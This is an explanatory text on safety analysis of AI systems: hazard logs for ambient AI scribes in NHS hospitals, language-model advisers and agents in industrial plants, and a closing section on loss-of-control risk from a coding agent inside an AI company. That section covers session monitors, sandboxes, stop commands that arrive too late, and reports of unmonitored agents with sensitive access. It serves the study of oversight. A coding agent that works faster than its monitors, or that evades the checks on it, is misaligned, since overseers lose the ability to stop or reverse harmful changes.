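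The instructions to the clinician matter too. "Review the note before signing" doesn't specify what the surgeon should compare the note with. If she relies on her memory after seeing three more patients, "Restart warfarin" looks like an ordinary sentence. "Check every medicine and dose against the transcript" gives her a specific task, though she may skip it when the clinic runs late.

The two hazard logs might contain the following entries. The ratings are illustrative.

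| Entry | Maker's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft reverses an instruction about a medicine | A signed note tells the GP to restart warfarin too early |
| Causes | The software misses a "not" or drops a condition | The room is noisy; the surgeon signs twelve notes together at the end of the clinic |
| Rating before safeguards | Major severity, high likelihood: 4 | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
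| Safeguards | The draft highlights medicines and links them to the transcript; the instructions tell users to check them | Surgeons sign each note before seeing the next patient; a pharmacist checks changes to high-risk medicines |
| Rating after safeguards | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner | The maker's product manager | The head of the surgical clinic |

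The severity stays the same throughout because none of these safeguards makes a bleed less serious. They only make it less likely.

The hospital's first rating is 3 because it accepts the maker's safeguards as already in place. Another hospital might start from 4 because it thinks the first rating should assume no safeguards. In *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, Safehand finds that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", two column headings in NHS England's template, in many different ways. Safehand runs more than 25 courses a year and reports that the question always comes up.

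The confusion can hide a serious mistake. The maker's rating fell from 4 to 3 partly because the maker instructs the surgeon to check the medicines. If the hospital then lists "surgeon reviews the note" as a new safeguard and lowers the rating again, it counts the surgeon a second time. The factory vehicle's remote operator and emergency stop raised the same problem, but both appeared in one calculation. Here each log looks reasonable on its own, so the double counting is visible only to someone who compares the two.

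### What only the hospital can know

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's hazard log to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, and to record updates, so that the deploying organisation can make its own informed assessment. From the log in the example, the hospital could learn that the software sometimes drops conditions, that the highlighting is meant to help, and how much risk the maker thinks is left.

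The maker can't know who will be in the room. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were present. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described one draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and another that included a discussion about chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to talk about someone else. A children's clinic, where a parent does much of the talking, should therefore rate these errors as more likely than a clinic where patients usually come alone.

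Interpreters' mistakes are another problem. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used five scripted Spanish and English consultations in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, and found that scribes carried such mistakes into the notes. A scribe can therefore transcribe every word correctly and still produce a wrong note. Checking the draft against the English part of the transcript wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that part contains it too.

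The hospital also knows what happens to a note after the doctor signs it. An error in the note could reach a pharmacist within minutes if the software copies medicines from the note into the patient's medication list, but there is more time to catch it if a secretary types a letter from the note two days later.

The hospital also has to report errors to the maker. DCB0129 requires makers to keep managing risks after product changes and in light of incidents that customers report. If the surgeon corrects "Restart warfarin" and moves on, as most people would, the maker never hears about the error, and the error's likelihood rating stays too low. The maker, in turn, needs to tell the hospital when it switches to a new language model, so that the hospital can carry out a management-of-change review.

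### How often the drafts are wrong

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, of which 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 came from a US collection, and 40 were written for the study. The three scribes produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors they examined, 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). For the British recordings alone, the figure was 99 of 228 notes, or 43.4%.

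The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many real clinics would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8%. But two of the products also described physical examinations in telephone consultations, which a patient record would not have prevented.

A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the surviving errors without knowing which items had been rejected, and upheld 20. An independent clinician upheld all 12 surviving errors in a separate sample. However, both also judged every rejected item in their samples to be an error. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error.

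The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the review is. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, the share of possible errors that the same model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. When a hospital compares one supplier's "5% error rate" with another's "20%", the difference may reflect how the suppliers count errors more than the quality of their products.

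Doctors who checked AI drafts of their own notes found errors in a similar share, about 32%. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians assessed 356 of their 7,545 AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and inaccurate or misattributed information from the visit in 9.3%. In 19 notes (5.3%), they judged that an error would pose a serious risk if left uncorrected. The physicians did not compare the drafts with a recording, so they may have missed some errors.

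Notes written by people contain errors too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These figures are based on a different standard from the 31.3%, so they don't show that people are worse.

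Thirty raters who did not know the source of each note scored notes from eleven AI products below those from eighteen human note-takers on every measure of quality, and the American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as particular weaknesses. The test used only five standardised cases. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe makes its records safer would need to audit its existing notes before switching.

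### How much clinicians catch

Others besides NHS England rely on the clinician's review. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents from several countries, finds that they converge on verification by the clinician as the central safeguard but define verification differently. Some treat it as the author's confirmation that the note is true and complete, while others treat it as a matter of record quality or professional discipline.

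The most encouraging figure is for ordinary speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review. But a speech recogniser mostly types what it hears, so its mistakes often produce a phrase that makes no sense. An AI scribe's summary can be fluent but wrong, or leave out a symptom without any visible gap. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

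*CARE* (2026) reports a small experiment with software, also called CARE, that flags content missing from medical summaries. Three clinicians independently highlighted 52.2% of the omissions it flagged. Some of the flags may have been wrong, and the clinicians were working on test material rather than on their own patients, whose visits they might have remembered. The result suggests that a hospital should not assume its doctors catch nearly all omissions, but it doesn't establish what share they catch.

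In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of GPs reported finding errors in 10–30% of their AI-drafted documents, 41% said they corrected nearly all of them, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more verified less. That survey doesn't show whether they were checking the risky passages and skimming the rest, which would be a sensible use of time, or had become complacent.

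Records of edits have the same limitation. In Taylor and colleagues' data on edits for 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Those notes may have needed no changes, since physicians found no errors in 68% of the notes in the quality assessment. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, so "the clinician reviews the note" may describe very different safeguards depending on the clinician.

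Lack of time is probably part of the reason. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a GP with 25 appointments a day would spend nearly two hours editing. If the hospital has already used the time saved by the scribe to book more patients, a thorough review may no longer fit into the day.

To put invented numbers on the warfarin example, suppose a hospital produces 100,000 notes a year and one draft in 500 reverses an instruction about a medicine. That makes 200 dangerous drafts a year. If doctors catch nine in ten, 20 of them become signed notes, and if doctors catch half, 100 do. In both cases the chance that any particular note is wrong is tiny, so an officer rating the likelihood per note might choose "very low", while an officer rating it for the whole hospital over a year would expect the hazard to occur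 many times. The log should therefore specify whether likelihood is per note or per year across the hospital.

The hospital could replace the invented numbers by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings, but only while the recordings exist. NHS England advises hospitals to ask how long suppliers keep the audio, and the safety officer has a reason to ask before the hospital signs a contract.

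### A second reader

A hospital might add a second AI model that compares each draft with the transcript. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of this safeguard on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The eight versions marked down the flawed note in 79–94% of pairs where the error was added or altered text, but in only 50–63% of pairs where a fact was missing. Random guessing would have marked it down in 50% of pairs.

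Changing the wording of the request hardly helped. Detection improved more when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

Even the better method missed more than six in ten omissions. Clinicians also find omissions hard to notice and may miss the same ones, so a safety officer should not treat the checker and the clinician's review as independent. The checker would add more protection against a wrong dose than against a missing allergy.

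### How many hospitals have done the analysis

Both logs have to exist before anyone can compare them. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital health products they used and how many had safety case reports under each standard. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it.

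Where organisations provided compliance data, only 17.3% of deployments had reports under both standards, and about 70% had neither. The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its products. Thirteen organisations had both for all their products, while sixteen had no recorded assessment for any product. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, which may explain why the gap was not widely known.

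The study covers all kinds of digital products, many older and simpler than scribes, so the rate for scribes could be higher. NHS England published its scribing guidance and supplier registry partly to help hospitals do this work. The study also counts documents without measuring their quality. A hospital might have done a careful analysis and lost the report, or filed a report copied from another hospital.

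### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply in England, but it also divides duties between makers, which it calls providers, and deployers. Four of its articles on "high-risk" systems cover much of the same ground:

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it dangerous.
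- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and report serious incidents.

Article 14 makes review partly a design problem. If a scribe shows a finished note with a large "approve" button and hides the transcript three menus away, its provider would struggle to argue that doctors can oversee it effectively. In its guidance, NHS England also asks for easy ways to correct errors, but puts more emphasis on the user's responsibility to review.

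Whether a scribe counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a medical device that an independent body must assess. A device that its maker may certify alone does not qualify on this ground. An EU law that entered into force in July postponed the start of the duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

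Unlike DCB0160, Article 26 does not require a hospital to analyse the hazards of its own deployment. A hospital in the EU could follow the provider's instructions and train its surgeons without recording that they sign twelve notes in one batch at the end of a noisy clinic.

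## Language models that advise plant operators

Unlike an ambient scribe, a language model in a control room mostly reads documents rather than writing them. The developer gives it the plant's procedures, drawings and alarm lists, and operators ask it what an alarm means or what they should do next.

A language model can turn a flaw in a document into confident advice to the operator. The five-step batch procedure discussed earlier specifies when to stop adding reagent but not when to start again. An operator whose batch has cooled to 25 °C won't find a restart temperature in the printed procedure, and may call a chemist. If she asks a language model instead, she might get the answer, "The batch is no longer too hot, so you can continue with step 3." If she followed this advice, she would feed reagent into a cold batch, where it can build up unreacted.

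A model may give wrong advice because it misreads a correct document or uses a drawing that nobody has updated since the last modification. If operators get a procedure through a model, a procedural HAZOP team also has to ask how the model could misstate each step.

### Misreading a correct drawing

GE Vernova, which makes control systems for gas turbines, ran into this problem while building an assistant for power plants. A turbine's controller runs a large network of small logic blocks and automatically shuts down, or "trips", the turbine under certain conditions. To explain a trip, engineers trace signals backwards through diagrams of the logic, which can take hours.

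*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a first prototype in which a model read these diagrams one page at a time from a 6,979-page PDF. Only 51% of the connections it extracted matched the control logic, and it copied 36% of the equations exactly. It sometimes left out the symbol for "not", which reverses a condition, just as the AI scribe reversed the surgeon's instruction by dropping "not".

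The results from individual pages had looked plausible. The model got 75% of the equations right on a sample of 100 pages, so a team that tested only the sample would have been too optimistic. A newer model would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but no model can follow a connection onto the next page if it is given only one page at a time.

The developers gave up on the PDF and learned from controls engineers that the design software could export the same logic as a table. The table lists every connection and loads in under ten seconds. A team analysing an adviser should therefore find out early whether the model reads the plant's original data or a printout made for people.

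### A process model built from written procedures

Many plants have no such export, and their processes are recorded only in written documents and operators' memories. FacProcessTwin, a system from Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, uses a language model to turn written procedures into a diagram of the production steps, with live sensor readings attached. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on an Australian manufacturer's food-safety procedures, which describe 16 process flows for chilled, frozen and long-life products.

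The 16 flows contain 225 steps in total. The system found 214 of them and added 10 invalid ones. Its recall, the share of real steps it found, was 214/225, or 95.1%. Its precision, the share of extracted steps that were real, was 214/224, or 95.5%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either is low, and was 95.3%. The headline figure of 95.2% is the average of the 16 flows' individual F1 scores.

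F1 gives every step the same weight. The system left out the washing and peeling steps for one frozen product, and leaving out two steps that kill bacteria would have lowered the score by the same amount. Pulse and colleagues therefore also checked the labels that mark control points, including those critical for food safety. The system got 96.4% of these labels right.

The system then has to attach, or bind, each sensor reading to the correct step. The steriliser for long-life products has two temperature readings that could fit the sterilisation step, but only one comes from the holding tube, where the product has to stay hot for long enough. If the system binds the wrong one, the display might show a safe temperature while the product is too cold.

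In 20 cases like this, two readings competed for the same step. A version of the system that had to decide for itself bound 15 of the 20 (75%) wrongly, without alerting anyone. The full version refers such cases to the operator, which reduced silent errors to 0%. As Pulse and colleagues acknowledge, that 0% follows from the rule, because the system never binds a doubtful reading itself. They don't report how often the operator's answers were right. The 75% is more informative because it shows how dangerous guessing would have been. However, all 16 flows come from one document, so the 15 errors may be a few mistakes repeated.

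Referral also depends on the system detecting that a case is doubtful. The system created 32 extra bindings to a second cooker that the flows did not use, because the procedures do not specify which cooker a flow uses. A temperature from either cooker fits the step "cook", so the system detected no conflict and did not refer these bindings. An operator could then see the temperature of one cooker while the food is in the other.

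### When operators get many questions

The factory's operator had to answer about two questions per flow. This added little work compared with the time saved, since building a flow took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 31.8 minutes for one person working by hand. Pulse and colleagues leave it to a later study to test whether operators would accept the extra work.

A larger plant with 3,000 sensor readings, 5% of them doubtful, would generate 150 questions. If operators answer 90% correctly, 15 bindings will be wrong. That is far fewer than the roughly 112 errors expected at a 75% error rate, but operators will have confirmed those 15, so nobody is likely to check them again. If a tired operator starts accepting whichever option the model lists first, the error rate could rise back towards 75%.

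The plant could make the questions easier by showing each sensor's location and current reading. It could also include a few readings whose correct binding is already known, to measure how carefully operators answer.

Operators answer FacProcessTwin's questions during set-up, when they can walk over to the steriliser and look. But in a control room, an operator may have to answer an advisory model's questions while dozens of alarms are sounding, and she may have consulted the model because she doesn't know the answers.

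### Checking advice against a plant profile

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench*, a framework for testing industrial advisers, that tests should judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly recognise that a reactor is losing cooling and still recommend something that the procedure forbids or that would take effect too late. The framework also treats "ask a person" as an action that can be right or wrong.

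The framework compares each piece of advice with a plant profile, which consists of four files:

- The manifest identifies the profile and lists its contents.
- The system graph describes the plant's structure, its operating states and the possible changes between them.
- The safety-case graph contains what the checks need to know about evidence, hazards, permitted actions and their consequences.
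- The procedures file contains operating procedures and test cases, including the conditions under which the model must hand a decision to a person.

People write the profile, including its cause-and-effect entries, such as "loss of coolant raises the reactor temperature". The first release, from August 2026, has one profile for a reactor with a cooling jacket and one for a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points.

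A profile also depends on how much authority the model has. An advisory model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone. A supervised model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous model may propose actions within fixed limits. A model cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

This invented case follows the framework's rules. The reactor is at 78 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute, and the profile sets a limit of 90 °C. The coolant flow meter shows normal flow, but the profile marks the meter as unreliable. A supervised model advises, "Deposits in the cooling jacket are blocking heat transfer. Coolant flow is normal, so reduce the feed by 10% and check again in 20 minutes." Software turns this advice into a structured record, with fields such as action, diagnosis and evidence, and the record goes through five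 gates.

| Gate | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record | Is the record complete, and does the equipment exist in the profile? | Pass |
| T1: evidence | Is the evidence valid and up to date? | Fail: the advice relies on the unreliable meter |
| T2: hazard | Does the advice address the hazard that matters? | Pass: it addresses overheating |
| T3: action | Do the model's authority and the procedure allow the action? | Pass: a supervised model may propose a 10% reduction |
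| T4: consequences | Does the plant stay within its limits? | Fail: in a simulation, the reactor passes 90 °C after 14 minutes |

The advice is ruled "ineligible" and gets no score, although the diagnosis may well be correct. The advice fails T1 first and also fails T4.

Suppose the model instead advises stopping the feed and sending someone to check the coolant, citing two reliable thermometers, and passes every gate. It then receives a score:

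0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × action + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

With values of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.785. The usefulness value comes from tier T5, which ranks only advice that has passed the gates. The last tier, T6, checks whether a reviewer can reconstruct the verdict. Because the gates come first, advice that breaks a safety limit is ineligible however useful it is. In the factory vehicle's risk priority numbers, by contrast, one score could offset another.

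In distillation case D03, the model lacks the authority to act and has to refer the decision upwards. But a profile can also define when delay is unsafe. If the reactor will reach 90 °C in four minutes and the supervisor needs ten to respond, the advice "ask the supervisor" can fail at T4. An adviser therefore can't be sure of passing by referring every decision.

Misra and colleagues don't report results for any language model, so plants cannot yet use ADMITBench to find out which model gives safer advice, or how often a correct diagnosis comes with a bad action. The test cases are also public, so future models may have been trained on them.

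Misra and colleagues warn that the verdicts can be misleading if the profile contains incomplete procedures, unreviewed cause-and-effect entries or wrong safety constraints. The problem is worse if the profile and the adviser draw on the same documents. Suppose engineers build a profile for the batch reactor from the five-step procedure. The model advises restarting the feed at 25 °C, and the profile contains no minimum restart temperature, so the advice passes T3. It fails T4 only if the simulation accounts for unreacted reagent. Otherwise, the same omission causes both the adviser and its checker to fail, which is a common-cause failure.

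Misra and colleagues state that ADMITBench does not replace HAZOP, LOPA, operator training or management of change. A HAZOP of the reactor could supply the missing temperature limit. The framework also doesn't test operators. An operator who has followed many good recommendations may not check the next one, and measuring how often this happens requires studies with people.

### Agents that handle faults in simulations

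Other researchers go further and let language models act on simulated plants. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a response to a known fault, a simulator tests it, and a check based on fixed rules either accepts it or returns it to the model with an explanation. If the model runs out of attempts, a fallback takes over.

When the cooling valve of a simulated reactor stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in all ten runs, usually after some feedback. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs and failed in the other six even with feedback. In a separate simulation of a mixing unit with a worn pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything needed but often also issued what an STPA team would call an unneeded command by starting the main pump, which should have stayed off.

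Both models are small and dated, so current ones would probably do better. Vyas and colleagues also note that the simulator can test responses only to faults that somebody has already modelled, and a better language model would not remove that limitation.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a larger simulation, the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test based on a real chemical process. When an alarm sounds, software gives the model a summary of the plant's condition. The model chooses one of twelve diagnoses and one action, such as changing a target value, switching on a prepared control function, doing nothing or shutting the plant down. The model can't move valves directly.

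The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs with basic controls alone and in none with Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort. A fixed table of rules prevented the same trips by using the same prepared functions, so avoiding them did not require a language model. The model was much better at diagnosis, naming the right cause in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the table. However, a run counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared at any point, and an operator who received three different diagnoses in an hour might not know which to believe.

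Across four model configurations, the plant tripped in 3 of 156 runs. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help. Only one of those interventions led to a trip, but operators advised by such a model would get frequent unnecessary instructions and might start ignoring them, as doctors do with false sepsis alerts.

The study also shows that results depend heavily on the information the model receives. At first, the summary included how close each safety limit was, but not how far the product was from its target composition. In one scenario the model did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the distance from target to the summary, the gap fell to 0.2 points. A hazard analysis of an adviser therefore has to cover the summary, including anything it leaves out, as well as the procedures.

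A checker examined each action before it took effect, partly by simulating it. But in two of the three trips, the danger built up through a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. The checker's simulation also doesn't include the actual disturbance to the plant, so the checker can approve an action that later contributes to a trip. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators.

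### Use in real plants

Far less evidence comes from real plants and buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models for heating and cooling. Four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam for US nuclear reactor operators. A good exam score would demonstrate general knowledge, but an adviser also has to know the plant's current state, such as which pumps are out for repair.

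Engineers at two gas power plants consult GE Vernova's assistant after trips and alarms. This account comes from the company's researchers, not the plants. The assistant runs on a server inside the plant because site rules forbid sending the data out. It can read alarms and past measurements but can't change controls.

The developers also reduced what the language model does. In a second prototype, the model decided how to search the control logic and sometimes answered without searching. In the current version, the model at most classifies the question as one of eight kinds before ordinary software does the search. The model then explains the result. In a test with 40 questions, average correctness rose from 85% to 94%, although another language model graded the answers. If a name could refer to several parts, the assistant asks the user which one they mean. One block name appears in more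 than 150 places in a single controller.

Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 at a unit where the assistant is installed. The assistant listed the conditions that could have caused the trip, and a separate tool found in the plant's records that a valve had not moved when commanded. This was a single case, examined afterwards. Because the plants do not send usage data to the company, nobody has reported whether operators find causes faster or make fewer mistakes.

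The search stops after a set number of steps, and the software records when this limit cuts the result short. If the model's explanation omits the cutoff, an engineer might mistake a partial list of causes for a complete one.

Fu and Gabriel warn that the explanations can contain errors even when the search result is correct, and their example may include one. In it, the model describes signals with names like "TNK14HS2" as tank levels and pressures. In the standard numbering of electrical control devices, 14 stands for an underspeed device, so the signals are more likely to be settings for the turbine's speed. An experienced engineer would probably notice the error, but a new one might inspect a tank. The plant could reduce this risk by giving the model a glossary of its signal names, but each edit to the glossary would need a management-of-change review.

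## A coding agent inside an AI company

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests the results, sometimes for hours at a time. Unlike GE Vernova's assistant, it can change the system it works on. AI companies use these agents on their own software, which can include the programs that train, test and monitor other models. A mistake by the agent can therefore damage a safeguard as well as a product. As OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

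In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent deployed inside a generic AI developer. They reconstructed the deployment from public documents, mainly by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and EU law, and filled gaps with assumptions. Their findings therefore describe a plausible company rather than a real one.

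The study is about loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary of the analysis around the company, so they count the company losing control of its own code as a loss, although for everyone outside the company it is closer to a hazard.

The study assumes that the company already has sensible safeguards, and looks for risks that remain despite them. Software monitors the agent's sessions, people review its code before it enters the shared codebase, and at least some agents work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.

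Carlucci and colleagues don't estimate probabilities because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no frequency to start from. They also decided against HAZOP, partly because it needs well-defined nodes and does not deal with adversaries. These reasons are only partly convincing, because FRAM, which they did use, does not deal with adversaries either, and a review policy has steps that a procedural HAZOP could examine. For example, applying the guide word "late" to the step "review each change before merging it" gives a review that happens after the code is already running.

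### Reading safety policies as a design

The study's first method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), comes from aviation. Fleming designed it in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015) for the stage when engineers have only a concept of operations, a plain-language description of who will do what. Urano applied it to civilian drones in *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, before regulators had established the rules for them.

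For each passage of the text, the analyst asks who or what is acting, and whether it gives commands, carries them out, receives them or provides feedback. The analyst uses the answers to draw a control diagram like the one in STPA, then checks whether somebody is responsible for preventing each hazard, whether each controller can act and see the effects, and whether two controllers could give conflicting commands.

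*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) demonstrates this on a US plan for aircraft to follow precise paths in space and time. Under the plan, air traffic controllers have two goals: to keep aircraft apart and to keep each one on its agreed path. If an aircraft strays and another is now in its agreed path, ordering it back serves the second goal but defeats the first. The remedy is a rule that separation takes precedence, with a separation alert that stands out more than the alert for leaving the path. An earlier analysis of the same plan had simply given "human error" as a cause.

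AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They built it from risk reports, legal duties, system cards (which describe a model's tests and behaviour) and companies' safety policies (which set out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable). For each part of the control diagram, they recorded whether the sources state it, imply it or leave it out. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as supported, violated or unknown.

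### What the documents leave out

The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in 21 control relationships. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and code review, although some of the 50 items concern whether these are fast enough or have enough staff. The documents contain much less about who sets the rules. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
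- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat

The second and fourth are legal duties, so outsiders have good reason to expect an answer. But the law places these duties on the company, and a document that repeats the law doesn't have to name an individual.

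The documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules (access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxes) but do not identify who writes the rules. This could matter a lot over time. If an engineer adds one command to the permitted list each week, a reviewer may find each one reasonable, but nobody is responsible for reviewing all 52 additions at the end of the year.

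Carlucci and colleagues report that the documents name someone who can widen a deployment, by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow it. However, one row of their own table gives the executive-level safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents still don't name a person who can pull back a model already in use when people stop trusting it. This gap is smaller than the one they report, but it would matter to an engineer who notices a problem at night and needs to know whom to call.

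### What a gap can tell an outsider

A company may do things it never writes about publicly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. The company restored limited access after adding safeguards. Someone at OpenAI could evidently restrict a deployment, whether or not a published policy names that person. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the missing owners may exist but be undisclosed.

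Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists a redacted appendix in its contents, and Anthropic (2025) removed text from the public version of a pilot report on sabotage by its models. An analyst should record "withheld" separately from "not mentioned", because withheld material exists in writing and an auditor could ask to see it.

Published statements can be wrong too. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after releasing it, to clarify that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. An analyst who used the first version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

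An accurate description of a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard always operates. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says that Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Nobody could have learned of that case from a policy describing how monitoring should work.

Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models. This admission is better evidence than silence because an outsider can learn something definite about practice from it, whereas a missing name only raises a question.

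Outsiders can also compare a company's documents with each other. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* compares the wording of Anthropic's policy with evidence that its launch partners had access to the model Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. Whether Anthropic broke its policy may depend on whether access for partners counts as a release, but readers can check the argument because both the rule and much of the evidence are public.

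STECA's results are therefore most useful as a list of questions for the company. For each unknown, Carlucci and colleagues say what they think the company should disclose.

### A stop command that comes too late

For STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, the study uses a simpler diagram with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. The safety team can stop a running copy of the agent. One unsafe control action is stopping it only after it has produced something harmful.

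Carlucci and colleagues give two possible causes. The team may recognise the problem but have to follow a procedure that takes too long, or the warning may reach the team late. Both can happen in the same incident, as in this invented timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent finishes a change that contains a serious mistake and starts its next task |
| 14:10 | A reviewer approves the change |
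| 14:20 | The new code starts running automatically |
| 14:30 | A member of the safety team sees an alert about the 14:00 session |
| 14:30–15:15 | The team waits for approval from a manager, who is in a meeting |
| 15:15 | The team stops the agent |

The 30 minutes between the end of the session and the human check match a figure that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents. The stop command works, but the faulty code has been running for 55 minutes and will keep running until somebody reverses the change.

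Letting the team stop the agent without the manager's approval would save 45 minutes but still be too late, because the code was running before anyone saw the alert. The company could instead hold each change until the monitor has checked the session. The study includes a similar requirement to slow the agent down or hold its output whenever oversight can't keep up. But an engineer who submits ten changes a day would wait half an hour for each, and would probably start asking for exemptions.

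Carlucci and colleagues link the late command to three hazards: excessive permissions, output that nobody has verified independently, and safeguards that do not match the model's abilities. Their list includes a hazard that fits better, an agent working faster than people can detect problems and intervene. This matters because in STPA the hazard determines the requirement. A team that followed the listed links might strengthen its safeguards without making them faster.

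### How FRAM describes work

A team using FRAM asks whether harm could arise even if every control works roughly as designed. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, starts from the view that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. Instructions never cover everything, so people adjust to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate and usually good enough, but occasionally several coincide and amplify one another.

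Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency make an object swing further and further. This is only an analogy, because a team using FRAM has no frequency to calculate. The variations can also cancel out, for example when a developer writes a vague request but a suspicious reviewer reads the result twice.

The team first lists functions (activities needed to reach a goal), such as "to fill a glass with water". It then works out how each function varies, looks for variations that could combine, and decides how to monitor or manage them. Hollnagel recommends starting with four to six main functions and adding detail later, whereas a HAZOP team examines one node closely before moving to the next.

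Each function has up to six aspects. The examples below are for the function "to merge a change into the shared code".

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A proposed change |
| Output | The result | New code in the shared codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automated tests are working |
| Resource | What the function uses | The reviewer's time |
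| Control | What regulates it | The company's review rules |
| Time | Limits on when or how long | A release deadline on Friday |

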